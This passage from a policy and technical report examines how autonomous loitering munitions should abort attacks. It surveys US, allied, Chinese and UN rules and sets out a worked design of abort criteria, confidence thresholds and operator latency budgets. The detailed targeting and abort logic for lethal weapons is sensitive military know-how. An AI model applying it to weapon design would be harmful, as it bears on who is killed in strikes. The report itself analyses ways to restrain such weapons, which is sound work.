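Another of the organisation's criticisms seems weaker. It argues that the new definition of an "unintended engagement" covers only force against the wrong target, and no longer unintended harm to others. But the full definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law, the ROE and the commander's intent allow. If the munition hit the right radar and killed a disproportionate number of people in the apartment building beside it, that would still be an unintended engagement.

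Outsiders cannot easily judge how well any of this works. The Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review under the 2012 directive, and in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. Human Rights Watch wants the reviews to be transparent and waivers to be rare. It also wants bans on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and on any autonomous weapon that targets people, regardless of its abort mechanism.

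### The update ordered in 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo calling for an "AI-first" fighting force. That month, the Pentagon also adopted a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of the AI models they supply, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The article adds that the order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

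The memo did not amend Directive 3000.09, so the requirement for human judgement did not change. The memo did make the directive more important, because a supplier that has agreed to any lawful use has no contractual grounds to object to a use of AI that is lawful but breaks Pentagon policy. The directive is then the remaining restraint on that use, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

On 5 June President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year afterwards (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The 2012 version was set to expire ten years after it was issued, so the main change is that revisions will be more frequent.

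As of early December 2026, no updated text appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished an update without publishing it. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public statement of the policy, and people outside the Pentagon cannot know what any update requires about terminating engagements.

The memorandum has no rule on ending an attack. It requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". The update must be consistent with this requirement, so dropping every means of intervention would be hard to justify. But corrective action could mean changing the software after a mission, too late to protect people near the target. The memorandum also bars suppliers from keeping any power to disable a system that US forces depend on, which restricts who may hold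 a stop control.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that month to ask what would change. Gallego (2026) describes the current directive as ensuring that weapons operate within geographic limits and allow for termination, and worries that a hurried revision could shorten testing and limit human judgement. Horowitz, who had overseen the previous revision, was less worried and told NOTUS that the military would want reliable weapons in any case, but he thought Congress could usefully pass a law defining the human role in the use of force.

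The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a draft defence bill for 2027, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require autonomous weapons to let human operators supervise them and to include "methods for intervention or termination". It would also require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, records of how each weapon selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses.

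The draft is stricter than the directive about intervention. The directive lets a weapon stop itself at its limits, and requires that an operator be able to step in only if the weapon is of the supervised type. The draft would require a means of intervention much more widely. It is less clear how this would apply to a munition that had flown beyond radio range. An onboard timer might count as a method of termination, but supervision by an operator would seem to need a working link.

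Since 2023 the directive has incorporated the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on how the Pentagon follows its guidelines for responsible AI. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects do not always follow the guidelines closely, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

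### Britain, NATO, Australia and China

Other governments have published less about stopping an attack. Britain's main rulebook for military AI, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight". A broader British policy from 2022, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Both quotations are taken from a comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website.

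These phrases set standards for how far people should be involved, but neither specifies when a weapon must break off. The 2022 policy also argues that real-time supervision can be an unnecessary constraint, for example when a ship must defend itself against hypersonic missiles faster than any person could react. On this view, a person can exercise control by setting a weapon's limits in advance, much as the commander does in the example.

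NATO's AI principles, which the allies agreed in 2021 and revised in 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy lists the same ability as an example of an appropriate safeguard. The United States launched this non-binding text in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it.

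The wording is close to that of the Pentagon's ethical principle and has the same gap, because it covers only unintended behaviour. A munition that dives at the correct radar, within its permitted area and time limit, is behaving as its designers intended, even if a family has just walked up to the target. Someone should probably stop that attack, but it would not trigger a safeguard against unintended behaviour.

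Australia has been more reserved, and did not join the 42 states that issued a joint statement in favour of meaningful human control at the UN talks in September 2025. The Cove calls Australia's position permissive in form and aligned with AUKUS, its security partnership with Britain and the United States. In 2023 the three countries and several others proposed draft articles for the talks. The proposal would have states limit a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation, and mentions self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms as possible ways to do this.

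The ability to stop a weapon is central to China's stated position. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It listed five characteristics of the unacceptable kind: lethality, a complete absence of human control, indiscriminate killing, an ability to learn beyond human expectations, and "impossibility for termination", which means that nobody can end the weapon's operation once it has started. Acceptable weapons remain under human control, and people can suspend them at any time.

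If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing that a military would want to buy. A munition with a simple off switch would not be banned. But the description of acceptable weapons is stricter than anything in the US directive. Taken literally, it would exclude the example munition as soon as jamming cut its link, and during the last 3 seconds even if the link were perfect. Many weapons would fall between the two categories, and the paper does not explain how states should treat them.

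### The UN draft and the Geneva decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocol on mines sets the 30-day and 120-day limits. A group of experts has worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revises after each round of talks. The May 2025 version would require context-appropriate human judgement and control. It would also limit the types of targets and the duration, area and scale of operation, including, where appropriate, through mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

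This wording resembles the US approach of fixed limits more than the Chinese idea of suspension at any time. Unlike the mine protocol, it sets no deadlines or permitted failure rates, and the words "where appropriate" would leave each state to decide whether its weapons need such a mechanism. States had not agreed on it.

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva decided to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision does not require any weapon to have an abort mechanism, and national policy will remain the main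 source of such requirements until at least late 2028.

| Policy or text | What it requires on stopping | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 | End the engagement or seek operator input if time runs out; after a lost link, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms may not choose new targets | Replaced in 2023 |
| US directive, 2023 | End the engagement or obtain operator input if the weapon cannot finish within its limits of time, area and other constraints | Pentagon policy; update ordered, no public text |
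| US Senate committee bill, June 2026 | Methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control | Draft legislation |
| Britain | Human oversight and involvement suited to the context | Ministry policy |
| NATO principles | Ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour | Agreed by allies, not a treaty |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate | Non-binding |
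| Australia, with the US, Britain and others | Limits on targets, duration and area, with self-deactivation as one possible means | 2023 proposal |
| China | People can suspend acceptable weapons at any time | 2022 working paper |
| UN rolling text, May 2025 | Limits on targets, duration, area and scale, with self-destruct or self-deactivation where appropriate | Draft, not agreed |

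## Writing abort criteria into orders and rules of engagement

Under published policies, the commander must set the actual limits of an attack and write them into an order. Armies have long written such limits into orders for human crews. The US Army's doctrine for air assaults, in which helicopters land infantry near an objective, is a detailed public example.

### Abort criteria for people

The Department of the Army's *Air Assault Operations* (2011), which the Army has since replaced, derives abort criteria from six factors:

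- **Weather:** cloud or poor visibility makes flying unsafe.
- **Available aircraft:** too few helicopters are fit to fly, so the force cannot build up as fast as planned.
- **Time:** a late take-off would lose the cover of darkness.
- **Combat power:** the infantry, artillery and attack helicopters fall below the minimum that the planners think they need.
- **Mission criticality:** other operations depend on this one, which can justify going ahead when another factor would normally stop it.
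- **Enemy:** certain units or equipment, especially air defences, appear near the route, the landing zone or the objective.

When a mission meets one of these criteria, the commander must decide how to proceed. The commander first considers a delay to correct the problem, then a diversion, and aborts only if neither would help. The rule is stricter for a single lift, meaning one round trip by the helicopters. A lift that meets a criterion aborts, but the mission continues. Loitering munitions need the same distinction between aborting one part of a mission and aborting all of it, because a munition can break off one dive and keep searching.

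The weather rule is the closest of the six to something a machine could follow. It sets minimums for two measurable quantities, cloud ceiling and visibility. These minimums apply everywhere the aircraft will fly and remain in force until an hour after the planned end of the mission, though a higher headquarters may waive them. Mission criticality has no measurable quantity, minimum, area, period or waiver authority, and a commander has to weigh it.

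In close air support, aircraft attack enemies who are near friendly troops. A controller directs each attack and can stop it by calling "abort" over the radio, and the pilot breaks off without waiting for an explanation. This commanded abort depends on a working radio and on a controller who knows what is happening near the target, so it cannot stop a munition that has lost its link.

Air-defence crews work under a weapons control status, a standing instruction that the commander can change with one word:

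- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at any aircraft they have not positively identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

The air-assault checklist calls for weapons hold along the helicopters' routes, which reduces the risk that friendly gunners will shoot them down.

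Weapons control statuses are useful for machines because they specify in advance what to do when a target's identity is uncertain. A crew that cannot tell whose aircraft is approaching may fire under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Under an equivalent of weapons tight, a munition would need positive evidence that it had found the right radar, and would turn away if it lost that evidence. Weapons hold is harder to adapt because an expendable munition has little use for self-defence.

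### What the handbooks on rules of engagement offer

The standing US rules of engagement date from June 2005 and were still current in 2020, according to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers. They predate the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons by seven years.

Rules of engagement for real operations are mostly secret, so unclassified handbooks are the best public guide to their wording. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers a menu of rules that any country can adapt. Many contain the word "SPECIFY", where the drafter must insert a distance, place, type of weapon or other detail.

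One rule in the menu requires crews to identify a target using a specified number or combination of means, such as thermal imaging, intercepted signals or direct sight. For the radar in the example, a commander could require both intercepted emissions and a camera image. Software could check whether it had both, but it might still misinterpret either one.

The handbook's model targeting checklist is harder to automate. A computer could check whether the radar is on a no-strike list, but the checklist also requires a judgment about whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Its last step permits the attack but requires continued monitoring, and reassessment if circumstances change. That step does not specify which changes would require reassessment, so an order with abort criteria would have to list them.

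The handbook has rules for satellites, computer networks and crowd control, but none for uncrewed or autonomous systems. Drafters can write their own under the spare rule numbers. The nearest existing rule may be the one on unobserved indirect fire, which the handbook permits only when a rule authorises it. A munition whose link has failed resembles such fire because no one can see what it is about to hit. A force that accepted the comparison would need a rule specifically authorising attacks after the link is lost.

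The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, a later guide from the US Naval War College, is also meant to help forces draft rules for training, exercises, war games and operations. The US Navy's legal handbook, revised in 2022, does address autonomous weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must follow the applicable rules of engagement. This requirement repeats the Pentagon's directive and does not specify what those rules should contain.

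Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, criticises US policy because the directive explains how to get approval to develop an autonomous weapon but offers little guidance on how to use one. Deveraux proposes a checklist for planning staffs that would cover flight paths, engagement areas and the time a weapon may operate without human contact, all of which a machine can measure. The limit on time without contact would also provide an explicit rule for lost links, which the directive lacks.

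Deveraux would rather forbid certain targets, such as people or wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, than list the only targets allowed. This leaves commanders free to judge each situation. It is sensible while a commander is still deciding, but riskier for software already in flight, because anything the drafters forgot to forbid remains open to attack. The Sanremo handbook's opposite approach seems safer for a munition. Under it, commanders must assume that they have no authority, beyond self-defence, for any action the ROE do not mention.

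### Why "abort if civilians are present" is not enough

If the order for the munition includes the phrase "abort if civilians are present", an experienced operator would have a fair idea of what the commander meant, but a programmer would not know what code to write.

An abort criterion that uses the word "present" needs to specify an area. If it means anywhere in the box, the munition could never attack, because the box covers 25 square kilometres and probably always has a civilian somewhere in it. If it means within 50 metres of the radar, the area is about 7,850 square metres, or roughly 1/3,200 of the box.

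"Civilians" is harder to define for the software. A camera can detect a person, but whether that person is a civilian is a legal question, and it may be impossible to tell from an image. If the software counts everyone as a civilian, the radar's own crew will trigger the abort whenever they step outside. If the crew normally numbers three, the commander could set the trigger at four people, but then three civilians sheltering beside an abandoned radar would not trigger it. Each substitute for "civilian" is wrong in some situations, and the commander has to choose which mistakes to accept.

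The phrase also omits how long the software must see someone. Suppose the camera takes 10 images a second and the software wrongly detects a person in 1 per cent of them, an invented figure. A final approach of 8 seconds produces 80 images. If a single detection triggers an abort and the errors are independent, about 55 per cent of attacks on an empty site would end in a false abort (1 − 0.99⁸⁰). Requiring five detections in a row would prevent most of these, but it would delay an abort by half a second, or 25 metres of flight. Some false aborts would remain, because a bush that looks like a person in one image will probably look like one in the next.

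Finally, the camera cannot see through a roof. "No person detected" means only that the system found no one in the camera's images, so the commander cannot take it to mean that no one is there.

A usable criterion therefore needs seven parts: an observable trigger, a sensor, a threshold, a minimum duration for the trigger, a fallback action, a report, and a named person who may override it. The commander's phrase might become "If the camera detects anyone outside the radar vehicle within 50 metres of the aim point, with a confidence score above a set value, for half a second, break off, circle, send the images to the operator and wait." Choosing that confidence value is a separate problem.

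The override needs particular care because it can mean two things. The operator may see from the images that the "person" is a bush and correct the mistake. Or there may really be a person there, and somebody may decide to set aside the rule and attack anyway. An operator can reasonably correct a mistake, but only whoever made the rule, or someone above them, should set it aside. Cole and colleagues similarly write that commanders may tighten the ROE they receive but cannot authorise their forces to exceed them. Nor can anyone override the law, so a commander's permission does not make a disproportionate strike lawful.

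The Sanremo handbook also provides a format for naming the person who can authorize an override. A "retained" rule has no effect until a specified commander activates it, for one case or for a set period, area or mission. An override could work the same way. A battalion commander would be able to grant one faster than a distant headquarters, which is one reason to take seriously Deveraux's warning against keeping release authority at unnecessarily high levels.

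### Orders that people and machines can both read

The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, has worked on translating orders into software since the 1990s, starting with robot submarines. The first, Phoenix, ran a program meant to reason somewhat like a submarine commander. The program worked at sea, but the researchers concluded that nobody could, in general, prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. For Phoenix's successor, Aries, they used a fixed set of states and transitions, much like a flow chart, and checked every possible outcome.

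*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) extends this approach to missions that may involve lethal force. Raytheon, the missile manufacturer, funded the work. Staff write the order in a structured vocabulary, test it for logical coherence, and run it in simulation, repeating these steps until the order is ready.

The Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL) is a vocabulary based on XML, a text format with labelled fields, and its terms stay close to ordinary naval language. Software can convert an AVCL order into the command languages of many robots. It can also store mission results in the same format, so staff can compare what they ordered with what happened. The aim is for the officer who approves a mission and the vehicle that carries it out to work from the same description.

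An AVCL mission consists of phases that each end in success, failure or an exception, and the order states what follows in each case. For instance, if a vehicle deploys successfully, it goes on to the next phase. If deployment fails, it tries to fix the problem, and if there is an exception, it holds or waits for instructions.

*Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, an earlier position paper by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017), called the third result a "constraint". It could mean that finishing the phase would be unethical, that time had run out, or that the vehicle could not tell whether it had succeeded. The last meaning is especially useful for abort criteria. If smoke hides the radar, the munition cannot determine whether people are at the site, and the order should specify what it does next.

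This structure makes it practical to check every outcome. The researchers have simulated an eight-phase mission to recover a sailor who fell overboard. Eight phases with three results each have 24 exits, which a person can check by hand. If no phase repeats, such a mission has at most 3⁸ (6,561) routes, and a computer can follow them all.

Missions that repeat phases, such as searches, need a condition that ends the repetition. Brutzman and colleagues list several, including a maximum number of attempts, a deadline, low power, damaged equipment, a hazard to friendly forces and a human decision to stop. These conditions closely resemble abort criteria. In 2020, the group still listed expressing termination conditions precisely in AVCL as future work.

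### What automatic checking can prove

The researchers built the Mission Execution Ontology to check the meaning of an order as well as its format. The ontology formally describes missions, goals, intended outcomes, constraints, end conditions, vehicles and their features, and how these relate. Software turns the order into short three-part statements, such as "this mission includes this goal", and a reasoning program checks them for contradictions. For example, it could find that the order needs a thermal camera but the ontology lists the chosen vehicle as having none.

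A missing abort criterion is harder to find than a contradictory one. The ontology is written in the Web Ontology Language, which treats anything the author left out as unknown rather than false, so an attack order with no time limit contains no contradiction. To find the omission, somebody must write a query for attack phases without a time limit. The researchers use similar queries to check whether an order meets its prerequisites and constraints, and they aim to check it against tactical policy and ROE as well.

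Checking an order with suitable queries can establish that every result leads to a defined next step, that every repetition ends, and that a human approval comes before each use of lethal force. It cannot establish that the camera will detect a person, that 50 metres is a sensible distance, or that the attack is lawful. For example, a check can confirm that the order requires the munition to break off when it detects people, but not how often the munition will detect them.

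In one of the 2020 report's scenarios, a hospital ship appears to be emitting a warship's signals because an adversary is exploiting it. Under one version of the order, a robot swarm reacts at once and attacks a friendly or neutral ship, which the report calls a war crime. Under the other, a human must confirm the ship's identity and authorise lethal force. The first version could be coherent, and would pass a check for contradictions unless somebody had already written in the rule it breaks. Simulation could expose the problem if somebody thought of the scenario.

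Brutzman and colleagues conclude that well-defined orders and secure data let humans keep control at long range, even when communications are poor. This is plausible for control over what the machine is told to do, but their scenarios and simulations do not show that a vehicle's sensors would recognise the conditions in its orders in a real battle. Enforcing the orders in flight is also a separate job, for software such as Ronald Arkin's proposed "ethical governor".

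### Advance control directives

Somebody still needs to take responsibility for a machine-readable order. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on autonomous systems, has proposed that commanders do this through an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive in which patients record the treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. It is meant for operations that move too fast for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive. The commander deliberates beforehand and records what the machine may do and under which conditions, and remains responsible when the machine later acts.

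The idea suits the munition in the example because the commander has time to think before launch, while neither the commander nor the operator may have any during the final dive. But the instructions can be too vague. "Abort if civilians are present" leaves the programmer to guess what it covers, just as a patient who refuses "heroic measures" leaves the doctor to guess which treatments are heroic.

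The comparison is weaker on consent, because patients decide about their own bodies, whereas the commander's directive puts at risk other people who have not agreed to it. A patient who can still decide may also revoke the directive at any time, but the commander cannot once the link fails. A directive for a weapon should therefore be narrower than one for a patient and expire sooner.

### Eight criteria for the example

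The table applies the seven parts to the loitering munition. The operator has selected one radar, and the commander has chosen an empty disposal area outside the box. All the values are invented. If sensor data does not show whether a criterion is met, the munition treats the criterion as met.

| Criterion | Trigger and sensor | Threshold | Must hold for | Fallback action | Report | Who may override |
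|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera fault | Self-test finds a frozen or dark image | One failed test | 1 second | Go to disposal area | Fault and last good image | Nobody |
| Time | Clock and predicted flight time | Impact later than minute 30 | No delay | Go to disposal area | Time and position | Commander, by extending the permission |
| Lost link | Radio receives no authenticated message | Complete silence | 10 seconds | Return to where the link last worked | Stored until contact resumes | Commander, before launch only |
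| Area | Satellite navigation and camera locate the radar | Less than 50 metres inside the boundary | 1 second | Circle and ask | Radar's position | Commander, by redrawing the box |
| Identity | Signal receiver and camera compare the target with the selected radar | Either fails to match | 2 seconds | Circle and ask | Signal record and image | Operator, if the mismatch is an error |
| Lost track | Camera loses the radar during the dive | Radar absent from image | Half a second | Circle and ask | Last image of the radar | Operator, after finding it again |
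| Protective emblem | Camera detects an emblem on or beside the radar | Score above set value | Half a second | Circle and ask | Images | Commander, with new information that the target is military |
| People | Camera detects someone outside the vehicle within 50 metres | One person, score above set value | Half a second | Circle and ask | Images | Operator, if the detection is an error; otherwise commander |

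Because the lost-link hold time is 10 seconds and the munition cannot turn away in the last 3 seconds, a lost link stops the strike only if it occurs at least 13 seconds before impact, when the munition is 650 metres from the radar. A commander could reduce this distance to 250 metres by shortening the hold time to 2 seconds during the dive, but brief signal dropouts would then cause more false aborts.

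The operator can rarely override the people criterion during the dive, because responding takes 4 seconds and the criterion takes effect after half a second. The munition therefore breaks off first, and the operator decides while it circles.

### When two criteria conflict

Any one of the eight criteria is enough to stop a strike, so they can conflict only over what to do next. In this table, 17 of the 28 possible pairs have different fallback actions.

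The people and time criteria can conflict. At 29 minutes 50 seconds, the munition is 8 seconds from the radar when its camera detects two people beside the radar. Half a second later, the munition breaks off. Under the people criterion, it must circle and wait for an answer. But a circuit takes a minute, so any new attack would come after the permission expires, and under the time criterion it must leave for the disposal area.

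In this case the deadline should rank above the people criterion. Both criteria stop the attack and so spare the people, and the ranking decides only where the munition flies. If the people criterion came first, an armed munition would circle the radar with no permission to attack it. If the operator then reported, at 30 minutes 40 seconds, that the people had left and the attack could continue, badly written software might treat the report as permission to strike.

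The time criterion should therefore rank higher, and an override should lift only the criterion it names. The operator's message would then lift the people criterion but leave the time criterion in force. A commander who still wanted the radar destroyed would also have to extend the permission.

The same reasoning determines the order of all the criteria in the table. A camera fault comes first because several other criteria depend on images that are no longer reliable. The time limit comes next because permission to attack ends when it expires. A lost link ranks above the remaining five criteria because those require the munition to query the operator, who cannot answer without a link. Those five share a fallback action, so they need no ranking among themselves.

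An air-assault commander can change the ranking of abort criteria during the mission if the mission is important enough. A munition without a communications link cannot receive new instructions, so the commander has to settle the ranking before launch. Automatic checking can list every pair of unranked criteria that have different fallback actions, but a person must still decide which criterion takes priority.

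The order should also forbid the munition to explode near people anywhere, including after it has abandoned the attack, and this rule has to take priority over the list. Otherwise, the munition could kill people who are in the disposal area when it arrives, even if every criterion worked as written. Concern for people would still rank low on the list used to decide where the munition flies.

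## Setting thresholds for stopping

The abort criteria for people and protective emblems apply only when the camera software's confidence score is above a set threshold. If the threshold is too low, false detections of bushes and shadows will abort lawful attacks, and if it is too high, the munition will fail to abort when its camera sees people poorly. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many false aborts to accept to prevent one missed abort.

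### The simplest rule

Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, C_w the cost of a wrongful attack and C_a the cost of a false abort. If the munition continues, it makes an error with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_w. If it breaks off, the expected cost is p × C_a. Continuing is better when its expected cost is lower, which gives the rule:

Continue only if p > C_w / (C_w + C_a)

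The threshold depends only on how many times worse a wrongful attack is than a false abort. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the general problem of making decisions when some mistakes are worse than others.

This version of the rule assumes that correct decisions do no harm, although a lawful strike can still kill a passing motorist. It also needs the true probability that a target is lawful, which the software's confidence score may not match. If the software gives each target a 0.99 chance of being lawful but only 95 per cent of them are, five attacks in 100 would be wrongful, when the commander had agreed to one.

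The threshold should also change during the mission, because an early false abort does less harm than a late one. If a false abort in the tenth minute does a tenth as much harm as one in the last minute, then with the same C_w, the threshold would be about 0.999 in the tenth minute and 0.99 in the last. A single value for the whole flight would be too lax early on or too strict at the end.

### Why the commander cannot choose any cost

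The formula can justify almost any attack if it is given the right numbers. A commander who gave destroying the radar three times the weight of avoiding a wrongful attack would get a threshold of 0.25, so the munition could strike something that was probably civilian.

IHL sets no percentage for doubt, but it limits this freedom. Michael Schmitt explains in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023) that an attacker's judgement about a target must be reasonable in the circumstances. The Pentagon's revised law of war manual lists relevant circumstances, including the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. A commander must therefore give civilian lives a weight that a reasonable attacker would accept. The ROE can set C_w above that level, but nobody can set it lower to suit a mission. US forces have used standards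 such as "reasonable certainty" in Iraq and "near certainty" for some counterterrorism strikes, but neither phrase corresponds to a particular value of p.

Schmitt and Schauss reject a single threshold for all attacks. They instead compare the value of an attack's desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, with the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the probability of causing it. If the strike is certain to destroy whatever it hits, and destroying the radar is certain to have the desired effect, their condition reduces to the threshold rule, with the unintended harm as C_w and the radar's military value as C_a. They add that nobody should apply their formulas mechanically, because the values are impossible to express exactly. This is sensible advice for a commander, but software can only apply a formula mechanically.

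Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues that weighing the harms of error is not enough, and that soldiers must not kill anyone they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant, however valuable the target. Above this minimum, the required certainty depends on the harms of error, and killing an innocent person counts as worse than sparing a dangerous one. Schmitt and Schauss object that this brings non-legal ideas into the law. They also note that Haque's account covers people but not objects, such as the radar.

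Schmitt and Schauss also accept that speculation can never justify an attack, so the two sides disagree mainly about how high the minimum should be. A fixed minimum seems especially useful for a munition, because its software cannot detect that a commander has exaggerated the target's value. The munition would continue only if p exceeded both the minimum and the result of the formula.

### What an alarm means

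The chance that a detector's alarm is right depends on more than the detector's accuracy. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 attacks, and a protected person is present in 20 of them. For simplicity, assume that only those 20 attacks would be unlawful. The detector catches the protected person in 95 per cent of them and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the others. These rates are invented, and a force would need many tests to establish real ones.

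The detector stops 19 of the 20 unlawful attacks and 49 of the 980 lawful ones, so 49 of its 68 aborts, or 72 per cent, are false.

Breaking off after an alarm is still correct, because the probability that the attack is lawful is then only 0.72, far below the threshold of 0.99. An operator who saw these results might nevertheless conclude that the detector was useless and start to override it. If a false abort counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful attack as a loss of 99, the total loss over the 1,000 attacks is 148 with the detector and 1,980 without it. Calling off every attack would give a loss of 980, so under this rule a force with no detector should not attack at all.

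The same detector performs differently in other places, as the table shows.

| Protected person present in | Chance the attack is lawful after an alarm | Chance the attack is lawful without an alarm | Result of the 0.99 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attack in 10,000 | 99.8% | Over 99.99% | Attack, even after an alarm |
| 1 attack in 50 | 72% | 99.9% | Break off after an alarm |
| 1 attack in 5 | 17% | 98.7% | Do not attack, even without an alarm |

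The last row might describe a radar beside a busy market. The detector would miss one person in 20, and with so many people present, the lack of an alarm would not be reassuring enough.

The danger in the first row is different. If a commander wrongly believed that nobody ever went near the radar, software using that estimate would classify a correct alarm as probably false. It is safer to let any alarm stop the attack, whatever the estimate, and have a person check the images while the munition circles.

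*Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), by the former State Department lawyer Charles Trumbull, describes a hypothetical drone that hunts armoured vehicles. It recognises 99 per cent of them, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it came across 90 armoured vehicles and 10 buses, it would attack about 89 armoured vehicles and one bus. If it came across 10 armoured vehicles and 90 buses, it would attack about 10 armoured vehicles and nine buses. To reduce the danger without changing the detector, Trumbull suggests flying the drone at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools.

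### Checking more than once

Each check adds a chance of a false alarm, so the munition can reduce false aborts by checking less often. If it checks four times a second, and only during the 5 seconds of its final approach when it can still turn away, it makes 20 checks instead of 80. If each check still has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of a false abort falls from 55 per cent to about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰).

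A persistence rule requiring two detections in a row would lower this to about 0.2 per cent, again if the errors were independent, but would delay an abort by a quarter of a second.

The rule also makes the munition more likely to miss someone who appears late. Suppose a person walks into view with only two checks left, and each check has a 95 per cent chance of detecting them. If one detection is enough, the munition misses about one such person in 400. If two are needed, it misses about one in 10. A designer could reduce this risk by requiring two detections for most of the approach and only one at the end, when there is no time to confirm a detection.

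### The time budget

No threshold helps if the response comes too late. A person can stop the strike only if the problem appears far enough from the target:

Distance = speed × (video delay + reaction time + command delay + turn-away limit)

For the example munition, this distance is 50 × (1 + 2 + 1 + 3), or 350 metres. Only the software can respond within that distance. The people criterion must hold for half a second, so even the software cannot respond to someone who appears less than 3.5 seconds, or 175 metres, before impact.

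A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 52.5 metres in 3.5 seconds, so one just outside the 50-metre circle could be beside the radar at impact without triggering an abort in time. A wider circle for moving vehicles would help, but it would also cause more false aborts.

These figures are realistic for current weapons. *Elbit Systems Unveils SkyStriker* (IsraelDefense, 2017) reports that an operator can abort a strike by the Israeli company's SkyStriker up to two seconds before impact. The reference page *AeroVironment Switchblade* gives a limit of "a few seconds" for that weapon. The SkyStriker flies level at up to 100 knots, about as fast as the example munition, but dives at up to 300 knots (154 metres per second), according to UAS Vision.

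A faster dive gives the operator less time to respond. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives a typical delay of 0.25 to 1 second in each direction for remotely piloted aircraft that rely on satellites. If a SkyStriker had the same delays and its operator needed two seconds to react, the total, including the two-second limit, would be 4.5 to 6 seconds. At full diving speed, the operator could not respond in time to anything that appeared after the munition came within about 690 to 930 metres of the target. A direct radio link would usually be faster, which would shorten that distance. The distance would also be shorter if the two-second limit applied when the operator gave the command rather than when the munition received it.

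Delay may also make operators perform worse. Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly simulated dogfights with different delays between their controls and the aircraft. In the high-speed fights, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered their scores by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering in a dogfight is harder than pressing an abort button, so the result does not transfer directly, but it suggests that designers should measure operators' reaction times over the real link rather than on a bench with instant video.

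### Abort policies in reliability engineering

Reliability engineers, who study how systems fail, also study when a machine should abandon a mission. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) traces this research to a 2009 paper by Myers. The usual aim is to save the vehicle. A damaged drone may survive if it turns back, though its mission fails.

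Many of these models count "shocks", events such as bursts of electronic interference that may destroy the vehicle and weaken it if it survives. *Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two-component system* (Levitin and Finkelstein, 2026) describes a policy of aborting after a certain number of shocks, provided the last of them comes before a cut-off time. After the cut-off, the mission is close enough to completion that the vehicle should carry on.

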